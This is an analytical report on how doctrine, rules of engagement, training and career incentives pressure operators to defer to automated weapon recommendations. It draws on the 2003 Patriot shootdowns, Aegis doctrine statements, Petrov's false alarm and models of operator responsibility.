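# Blame when doctrine and rules of engagement require deference to automated weapon systems

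## Operators, automated recommendations and the rules between them

Some weapon systems use software to find and sort possible targets, then either recommend an attack or begin one unless somebody stops it. Armed forces have used them for decades, mostly against aircraft and missiles. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system entered service in January 1984. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, counts it in *Patriot Wars* among the first American weapons able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight. The operator at the console may in principle refuse what the system proposes, but whether they can do so in practice depends on more than the controls, including what the orders permit and what the crew has rehearsed.

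An engagement recommendation is a system's output that marks a track, person or object for attack. The term also covers a default attack that proceeds unless someone intervenes. An override is the operator's decision to reject, stop or delay what the system recommends. A deference rule is any rule, written or not, under which operators are expected to follow such recommendations, and an issuing commander is one who orders, approves or keeps in force such a rule. Moral and legal problems arise when an operator obeys a deference rule, the recommendation is wrong, and people die.

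### From radar track to launch

In the Patriot air defence system, for example, a battery has a radar, a control station for the crew, and a group of launchers, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (December 2020), divides what follows into building an air picture, classifying and identifying every track, evaluating the threat each track poses to what the unit defends, and controlling the engagement.

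Classification establishes what kind of object has been detected, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, while identification establishes whose it is. A common way to identify an aircraft is to send an electronic challenge, to which a friendly aircraft's equipment sends a coded reply. According to *FM 44-46*, a U.S. Army manual for soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles, the gunner then hears two beeps for a positive friend, one for a possible friend, many for an unknown aircraft, or silence for a malfunction. None of these signals means "enemy". The gunner engages or disengages based on both the signal and the rules of engagement, so a decision to fire on an "unknown" aircraft depends on those rules.

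In a Patriot battery, the software does much of this sorting, though people can add outside information and context. The next step is the judgement that the track is hostile and a valid target, which produces the engagement recommendation. The decision to fire follows. Hawley notes that the operator can still abort a missile after launch.

The operator can therefore override the system by disputing the label, refusing or halting the engagement, or destroying the missile in flight. An operator who acts later has less time and more to undo.

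### Approval and veto

Patriot has two modes, and the difference between them matters more to the question of blame than any other feature of the system. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. If the operator freezes or cannot decide, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots the aircraft down in automatic mode. A rule of deference requires the operator to authorise the engagement in semi-automatic mode and not to intervene in automatic mode. Hawley adds that automatic mode is close to all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can influence the engagement logic once it is running.

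American policy makes a similar distinction. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though software may still find, track, identify and prioritise the candidates. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Operator-supervised autonomous systems are a subclass designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot's two modes fit the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised descriptions fairly well.

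A system's classification as semi-autonomous depends on the operator having "selected" its targets. An operator who approves every target the software proposes has, on paper, selected each of them, so the system still counts as semi-autonomous however little thought the operator gave to the approvals.

US policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders keep citing a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. The Department of Defense directive instead requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that American diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness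 as deliberate in 2016, since the right level of judgment varies with the setting. The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July 2026, Tan described the 90-day review as still under way.

### What tells an operator what to do

Four kinds of instruction reach the person at the console, and they bind in different ways.

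Doctrine is an armed force's authoritative written guidance on how to fight. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines it as fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols, and says it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". The Secretary of the Army approves it. Doctrine differs from Army regulations, which cover administration, and from technical manuals, which cover equipment. Some of the Army's written policies carry penalties for departing from them, while others only describe an accepted way of doing things. *What Is Army Doctrine*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, likewise says that soldiers should treat principles as a starting place for new problems and not as checklists.

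Some doctrine is more practical. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) offers "doctrinal how-to-fight guidance" to readers who include tactical directors, who supervise engagements from the battalion, and tactical control officers, who supervise them in the battery. Formally, these readers may use their own judgment, but with a minute to decide, they may find the guidance hard to distinguish from an order.

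Rules of engagement are directives from a competent authority stating when, against whom and how a force may fight. They come down the chain of command and have the force of orders; under American military law, failing to obey a lawful order is an offence. The authority may belong to a different service from the operator's. Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and after Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a battery could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically authorised it.

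Rules of engagement mostly grant or withhold permission. A rule that an operator *may* engage any track the system classifies as hostile still allows the operator to hold fire. A deference rule removes that discretion, and it can do so without any change to the text of the rules of engagement if everyone in the unit reads "may" as "will".

Standing procedures are the step-by-step routines that a unit or a system's managers lay down for ordinary use. This report treats them as part of doctrine in the broad sense, but a procedure that a commander has ordered into use is much closer to a command than a statement of principle is. Procedures also determine the system's mode before the operator sits down. When the Army first fielded Patriot, for example, its guidance on tactical use ruled out the automatic mode. The operator has therefore usually not chosen whether the system will fire or hold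 fire if the operator does nothing.

Training determines what an operator does without reflection, though it is not an instruction that operators disobey. The U.S. Army's air-defence manual makes commanders directly accountable for their units' training and does not let them delegate that responsibility. Soldiers and crews must pass formal evaluations based on set gunnery exercises. A higher headquarters certifies the crews, who must recertify periodically and after events such as a major equipment change. An operator has therefore learned from an evaluator which response counts as correct long before facing a real aircraft.

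The Department of Defense makes the heads of the military departments responsible for developing doctrine, procedures and training for automated weapon systems, and for reviewing them periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy. It makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for doctrine that the services share. It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. An American operator under a deference rule is therefore told both to follow the system and to take care, and these instructions conflict exactly when the system is wrong.

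### Blame, guilt and discipline

"Holding someone responsible" can mean, among other things, blaming them morally or finding them guilty of a crime. Moral blame is a judgement about how a person chose, given what they knew and could do. A man who lets a friend take the blame for a window he broke deserves moral blame, even if no court ever hears the case. Criminal guilt is a court's finding that the accused committed an offence defined by law, usually with a particular state of mind such as intent or knowledge. For example, a court can find a soldier guilty of a war crime for knowingly shooting a prisoner.

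Military discipline is an armed force's control over its own members. It ranges from a rebuke or the loss of a post to court-martial, where it overlaps with criminal law. The milder measures don't require proof of a crime. After one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, an Army board recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal censure, for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. This is a moral objection to a disciplinary measure, and it makes sense only because a person can be disciplined without deserving blame. An armed force may punish someone for reasons that have little to do with what that person deserves, such as reassuring an ally or making the next crew more careful.

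### Justification and excuse

People who did something terrible can defend themselves with a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason why the act was not wrong, all things considered. A firefighter who breaks down a stranger's door to reach a child has a justification, even though breaking down doors is normally wrong. An excuse is a reason why the person is not to blame, or is less to blame, for an act that was wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the vial has an excuse and is not at fault.

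Whether an act is justified or only excused affects everyone else involved. If the firefighter was justified in breaking the door, nobody has a wrong to answer for, though someone may still have to compensate the owner. The nurse is excused, but a wrong was still done, so it is natural to ask whether the person who labelled the vial is to blame.

Cases of mistake blur the line between justification and excuse. Some philosophers hold that a person who acts on good evidence acts rightly even when the evidence misleads, so the nurse who trusted a mislabeled vial would also be justified. Others judge the act by the facts and treat the good evidence as an excuse. An operator who trusted a wrong classification is in much the same position as the nurse but, unlike the nurse, may have had a sign that the classification was wrong.

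### An invented case

In this invented case, an operator in an air-defence battery is guarding an airfield at night. The system classifies a track as a hostile missile coming towards the field. It is in the mode that needs her approval to fire, and she has about a minute to decide. The speed and heading fit the classification, and the electronic challenge has brought no friendly reply. But she notices that the descent does not fit, because the object is losing height slowly and steadily, much like an aircraft coming in to land. A rule requires the battery's operators to engage what the system classifies as hostile, and she approves the launch. The object is a friendly aircraft whose reply equipment has failed, and both of its crew die.

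In a variant of this case, only the mode changes, so the system will fire by itself when the minute runs out. She notices the same odd descent and does not stop the system from firing.

The deaths do not determine whether the operator was wrong to follow the rule. A rule that leads to disaster on a particular night can still be a good one, if operators who trusted their own doubts would have let more real missiles through. But even if the rule is good in general, following it might have been wrong given what she saw.

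If the operator was wrong to follow the recommendation, whether she is excused depends largely on the reasonable-alternatives condition, which says that a person is blameworthy only if she had another option that she could reasonably be expected to take. The operator had a minute to decide and was under orders, but she had a doubt. She could certainly have pressed the button to hold fire. Her excuse might instead resemble a soldier's plea of superior orders, or a plea of duress if holding fire would have ended her career.

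The people who wrote the rule, approved it, or kept it in force, perhaps after hearing of earlier misclassifications, may also be to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may instead absorb the moral and legal responsibility, despite having had little control over the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where early news coverage concentrated on operator error although the control room gave the operators misleading information about the state of the reactor.

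## How doctrine, training and incentives take away the option to override

The operator guarding the airfield had a working button for holding fire. Whether she could realistically use it also depends on the consequences she would have faced. An armed force can discourage operators from holding fire through written orders, training, or what happened to the careers of people who refused before. The table lists the forms of deference rule from strictest to least strict.

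| Form of deference rule | What an override costs the operator |
|---|---|
| Explicit duty to engage what the system recommends | Disobeying an order, with a possible court-martial |
| Rules of engagement that treat the system's classification as proof of hostility | Having to disprove the label, usually without the means to do so |
| Override only with written reasons or a second approval | Time, and a signed record if the operator turns out to be wrong |
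| Drills that never rehearse refusal | Improvising under pressure, in front of a crew that expects a launch |
| Quotas and tempo targets | A missed number and a poor rating |
| Promotion and inquiry practice | A slower career, or perhaps nothing at all |

### Written rules

An operator who holds fire despite an explicit duty to engage has disobeyed an order, and her only defence is that the order was unlawful or did not cover the case. Making automatic mode the default constrains her less, since she may still halt the system, but it makes halting look like interference. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

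Rules of engagement usually leave it to a person to judge whether a track is hostile. If the rules define a hostile track as one that the system has labelled hostile, that person has nothing left to judge. The operator at the airfield noticed a slow descent, but under such a rule her observation doesn't count against the label. She may still be allowed to hold fire, but she has no accepted reason to do so.

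A presumption can work in much the same way. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by CSET warned that the equipment for electronic challenges might malfunction, and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The presumption therefore applied when nobody could check it, although the manual acknowledged the fault that would make it false.

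Requiring written reasons or a second approval still lets operators override the system, but it slows them down. In semi-automatic mode the launch is on hold while the operator asks headquarters, so the delay matters less than in automatic mode, where the system can fire before headquarters answers. A log of overrides helps engineers find faults in the software, but if operators have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the system is always less work.

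### Drills, tempo and careers

Drills limit what an operator can think of doing in a minute, even though they don't forbid any action. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, draw on research into how experts decide at speed. An expert recognises a pattern in the cues, recalls the action that went with that pattern before, and quickly runs through it mentally before acting, rather than listing options and scoring them. A crew that has only ever practised firing at targets labelled hostile therefore has only that action to recall, and would have to invent another in order to refuse.

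This is a lot to ask of a beginner. Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. The air-defence specialists they interviewed often said that the entry-level certificate for Patriot crews amounted to a learner's permit, good for situations in which things are what they appear to be. Adding one trick scenario to the training won't fix the problem. Trainees recognise a scenario after about three runs and play to it, so they would learn to spot the exercise in which they are supposed to refuse. An Army inquiry was describing this gap when it complained about "rote drills" in Patriot training.

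Hawley and Mares also describe a trap in the operator's job, in which armed forces automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then leave a person in place to catch the machine's mistakes. They do not count "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendations as effective control.

Quotas and tempo targets reduce the time available for checking recommendations. If a headquarters expects a targeting cell to clear sixty recommendations an hour, a ten-minute check on one doubtful target uses up the time for ten. Nobody has forbidden the check, but the day's figures show the shortfall and usually omit any mistake the check prevented. The very quick approvals that Israeli officers have described for Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza, raise the same issue. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported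 that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that AI recommendations compress the time in which anyone can intervene, so human approval may not secure control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper calling for Congress to legislate a minimum of human involvement, argues that operators over-trust autonomy most in the conditions where it is most useful.

Promotion and inquiry practices are the softest form of pressure, and they work without an order from a commander. Operators see whom the service promotes and whom it blames. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in August 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew. *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts that later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. An operator could conclude that investigators look first for a person to blame, whatever the machine did, and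 that it is safer to follow the machine's recommendation because the operator can then point to it.

Proposals to hold operators accountable can make this worse if they leave stricter rules, such as a duty to engage, in place. Deveraux (2026) proposes a framework for autonomous weapons use, based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, in which operators answer for the missions they authorise. This is reasonable when operators have real authority, but under a duty to engage they would be answering for a decision that someone else had already made.

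### Aegis doctrine statements

On warships with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence combat system, some of the doctrine is program code. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, describes how crews load "doctrine statements" into the system's command-and-decision component. Each statement is an if-then rule whose conditions concern a track's position, course, speed and identity, its answer to an electronic challenge, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example is "if an air track is inbound at more than 600 knots, is within 20 nautical miles and has given no friendly reply, then engage it".

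The statements differ in how much they leave to people. In CSET's account, some only send the electronic challenge or assign a label such as "friend" or "hostile". A Drop-Track statement removes tracks from the display if they meet set criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter, which makes it hard for an operator to question them. Under an Auto SM statement, the system identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew to engage them manually. Under Auto-Special, it fires at anything that meets the conditions unless somebody halts it. Auto SM and Auto-Special correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic engagement modes.

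According to the Navy's own documents, crews can adjust this sort of doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' technical manuals, calls for them to explain how the crew manually inserts doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Before a deployment, Montgomery writes, the crew gathers the characteristics of likely threats in the region, and the operators write doctrine statements to match. They should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region. Combat-systems operators told Montgomery that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the captain. *Battle Orders*, a set of Navy course slides, advises captains to decide in advance how much latitude to give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf, in releasing them.

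A statement that permits automatic fire is therefore a decision to attack that the ship's command made before the track existed. The people who made it had time to think about threats in general but could not see this one. An ordinary deference rule takes effect only if the operator obeys it, whereas in Auto-Special the engagement goes ahead if the operator does nothing. To halt it, the operator must overrule the captain's earlier decision based on a few seconds at a screen, which may feel very much like disobedience even if no order forbids it. If the statement was badly written, or written for the ship's previous region, the mistake was made before the operator's watch began. Even its writers may not have foreseen the result. Montgomery attributes much of the operators' distrust of Aegis to their poor understanding of how the statements interact.

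In practice, the Navy favors human judgement. It requires a human step before launch, both in its doctrine statements and through a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Montgomery thinks this has become dangerous, and opens with a fictional destroyer whose crew has less than five seconds to stop a salvo of supersonic missiles. Favoring human judgement does not prevent terrible errors either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. CSET notes that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

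### An example in which overriding never pays

Suppose the air-defence battery has no duty to engage and requires no paperwork for refusals. An operator who overrides a correct recommendation lets a real missile through, which damages her career by 100 units on an arbitrary scale. If the recommendation was wrong, an inquiry follows whether or not she overrode it, and damages her career by 5 units.

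| | Recommendation correct | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides | 100 | 5 |
| She follows | 0 | 5 |

Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. The expected penalty is 100(1 − p) + 5p for overriding and 5p for following. The difference is 100(1 − p), which is above zero for every p below 1. If she thinks the recommendation is as likely to be wrong as right, the expected penalty is 52.5 for overriding and 2.5 for following. If she is 99 per cent sure that it is wrong, the figures are 5.95 and 4.95. They are equal only if she is certain that it is wrong, and even then she gains nothing by overriding.

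Following the system has the lower expected penalty because the inquiry treats a correct override and an obedient mistake alike, so she gains nothing from good judgement to offset the risk of being wrong. This would be true at every p below certainty even if the penalty were 1 instead of 100.

More generally, let W be the operator's penalty for a wrong override, c the penalty for a correct one, and M the penalty for an obedient mistake. If M is greater than c, overriding is in the operator's interest once p exceeds W / (W + M − c). Sparing operators the inquiry after a correct override, so that c is 0, lowers the threshold to 100/105, or about 95 per cent. To lower it to 50 per cent with c still at 5, the force would have to raise M to 105, which would mean severely punishing operators for doing what it had encouraged them to do.

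If a missile that gets through would do as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, holding fire is less harmful, and so better for everyone else, whenever p is above one half. But her own incentives push her to fire even when p is between one half and certainty.

The example leaves out conscience. Dread of killing a friendly crew would give an operator another reason to override the system, and dread of letting a missile through would give her another reason to follow it. She also has no reliable way to estimate p in a minute. The arithmetic still shows that a force can make refusal irrational for a careful operator who puts her career first, without forbidding it. Whether the threat to her career excuses her for following the system is a separate question, closer to the law of duress.

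### How observers judge those who follow and those who depart

In the example, an inquiry would be as hard on someone who made a mistake by following the system as on someone who correctly overrode it. Experiments suggest that outsiders may instead favour the person who followed the system.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who receives treatment advice from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Respondents judged how reasonable the doctor's decision had been. When the system advised standard care, they judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care brought no comparable advantage.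 Respondents apparently gave credit both for following standard practice and for agreeing with the system. An operator who follows a recommendation that matches the drill would get credit for both. However, the respondents were lay people judging doctors, whereas a military board knows far more about the system and has its own interests in the outcome.

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys in which respondents read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that could either strike a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the machines thought the machine should launch, and respondents held human and machine to the same norm. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, and did not show the same pattern towards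 the machines. Malle and colleagues attribute the difference to the pilot's place in a chain of command, which provides a justification that people less readily extend to a machine. Some of the leniency towards the pilot who launched may reflect agreement with the strike, which most respondents favoured, but that can't be the whole explanation because they favoured it for the machines too.

### Petrov's false alarm

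The best-known override took place in a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when an automated system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to higher headquarters. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 paper by Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, Petrov thought a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and suspected the new computer system. He reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

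Petrov did not control a weapon, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But he had a written duty to pass on the machine's output, and he broke that duty. By his later account, his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He never got the reward. He believed that honouring him would have meant punishing the influential people responsible for the faulty system. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, though he denied that the army had forced him out.

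Petrov's treatment looks much like the upper right of the incentive table, a modest penalty for a correct override. This is one man's recollection, and one case can't show how armed forces usually treat such people. It does show that an officer can still override a machine when doctrine forbids it, at least if he has a strong reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on its data, as Petrov had from strategic common sense.

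CNAS gives another example in which independent evidence mattered, although in this case a headquarters supplied the target coordinates. During the 1999 Kosovo air campaign, an American weapons officer was steering a missile towards a suspected radar site. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the missile into an empty field.

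### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to put a number on how much a person adds to what a system does. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Let Y be the system's classification of an object as a target or not, and Z the outcome, which is that the crew engages the object or doesn't. Human responsibility is then

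Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the classification. In their model of a weapon operator, the human choice X settles the outcome, so the formula can also be written H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose the system classifies half of all objects as targets. An operator who always accepts its classification engages exactly that half. The classification then determines the outcome, so H(Z | Y) is 0 and her score is 0. If she departs from the system one time in ten, at random and in both directions, her score is about 0.47. At one time in a hundred, it is about 0.08. If she engages everything, H(Z) is also 0 and the fraction is undefined.

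Douer and Meyer also modelled a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is and so relies on it more as it improves. The human share falls below 20 per cent when the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the system is more than three times as good. The model ignores time, so it gives the same score whether each attack needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

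The model assumes that the value an operator attaches to an outcome does not depend on what the system recommended, an assumption that bears directly on deference rules. It fails in the incentive example, where the penalty for letting a missile through is 100 if the operator overrode the system, and would presumably be much smaller if the system had classified the track as harmless. An operator who responds to such penalties will accept the system's recommendations more often than her own evidence warrants, and her score will fall for reasons unrelated to the system's quality.

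A low score does not show that the operator is blameless. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from a person's assigned role, legal liability and moral responsibility. Their measure is an average over many possible events, while blame concerns what one person did on one night. It also captures only whether the outcome varies independently of the machine, not why. An operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1, while one who reverses every recommendation scores 0 because the system's classification still determines the outcome. Someone who accepts every recommendation out of laziness gets the same 0 as someone whose commander would court-martial her for refusing, although only the second lacked a reasonable alternative.

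## Two documented cases: Patriot in 2003 and Lavender in Gaza

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Together, several inquiries recorded what the crews saw, roughly how long they had to act, and what the Army had taught them to do. The evidence on Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, is much thinner. It comes mainly from officers who spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes their accounts.

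### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the British Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the work of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

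The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, was coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic challenge and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and they fired. The rules of engagement allowed them to attack anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the board found that they had complied with those rules.

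Patriot's criteria for recognising hostile missiles were part of the problem. The software used flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly reply. Its settings were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The board thought the settings should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

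A reply to the encrypted challenge, known as Mode 4, would have prevented the classification. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure could presumably have disabled both modes.

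The codes may have been missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no data link of their own and knew little about what else was in the air. The board thought a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

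According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". It covered generic threats but did not concentrate on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew could therefore have waited, and waiting would probably have saved two lives, but they had no way of knowing this. If the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. The invented operator at the airfield noticed something odd about the track, but the published findings do not suggest that the crew did.

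It is uncertain how long the operator had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and since the system labelled it. The British figure probably deserves more weight, since the board was investigating this one event and Hawley mentions his in passing. The difference matters because an operator can check much less in ten seconds than in a minute.

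### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley wrote in 2017 that they left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This in effect made holding fire the default again, because the system could recommend an attack but could not carry one out until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

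On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the shootdown, based on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. Each report made the others seem more credible. Two Patriot missiles were launched, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

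Three stations agreed on the track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radars. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because batteries that run the same software and suffer the same interference can all be wrong at once.

Accounts also differ on what people at the command centre decided. The Post reports that the centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's version, the tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. He either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, there was no incoming missile, and the Patriot interceptor found the F/A-18 after switching on its own seeker as it neared the false track.

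*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a mirror copy of a news story on NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command's summary more fully. According to the summary, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two missiles then launched, but proper procedures for obtaining launch status "were violated in the process". This fits Hawley's version better than it fits a deliberate order to fire. If he is right, nobody on the ground chose to shoot at that moment. The standby rule had made one action the only safeguard, and the director removed that safeguard without realising.

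### What the Army knew about the software

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to look at both shootdowns. He was worried about operators' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than get another reconstruction of each launch. In the summer and autumn of 2004 the team read the inquiry papers, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

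US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach operator training, tactics or standing procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested that assumption. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

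The Army therefore had evidence about how likely a recommendation was to be wrong, and the crews at the consoles did not.

Training made the gap worse. Crews practised routines until they could perform them smoothly, and evaluators took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army board of inquiry complained of rote drills and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery control station and at battalion headquarters. Hawley therefore warns against blaming operators too much, and traces the problem to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders.

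Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned about automated command and control in an unpublished 1992 paper. He had also argued, without success, for caution in using the automatic mode, and the shootdowns vindicated him. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions about training and doctrine. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. Such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq nine ballistic missiles arrived over 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace.

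That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier unreliable when it reports a missile. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 20,500 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would make two mistakes, and with nine real missiles, 2 of its 11 missile labels would be wrong. An instructor could truthfully tell a crew that the system was right about more than 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, and the next missile label would still have almost a one in five chance of being on a friendly aircraft. (The actual number of misclassifications may have been higher, because the eleven engagements include only tracks that somebody fired at.)

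The 18 per cent error rate also combines two different labels. Ten of the eleven engagements were against tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, and one of those labels was wrong. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate for that label, but these engagements suggest that operators had much better grounds for trusting the system about ballistic missiles.

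The Defense Science Board was just as critical of Mode 4, which it said "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. A missing reply was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than the classification criteria implied. Batteries were also poorly connected to other air-defence systems, so a crew could not easily compensate with information from elsewhere.

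The same panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, so trusting the system is not always foolish. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### What changed afterwards

The RAF board made twelve recommendations. Those in the Ministry of Defence summary mostly concern things Britain could change, such as further research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails and closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added a check of that equipment after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Patriot's firing doctrine belonged to the US Army, so the board could only send the Americans its report and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

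In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Hawley's team asked the Army to rethink the operator's role and develop more expert crews. The Air Force made the most immediate change by withdrawing Patriot's authority to engage, which left little room for another mistaken launch. But the time available against a ballistic missile is often too short to ask for permission, so Hawley thought the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defense was never tested. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

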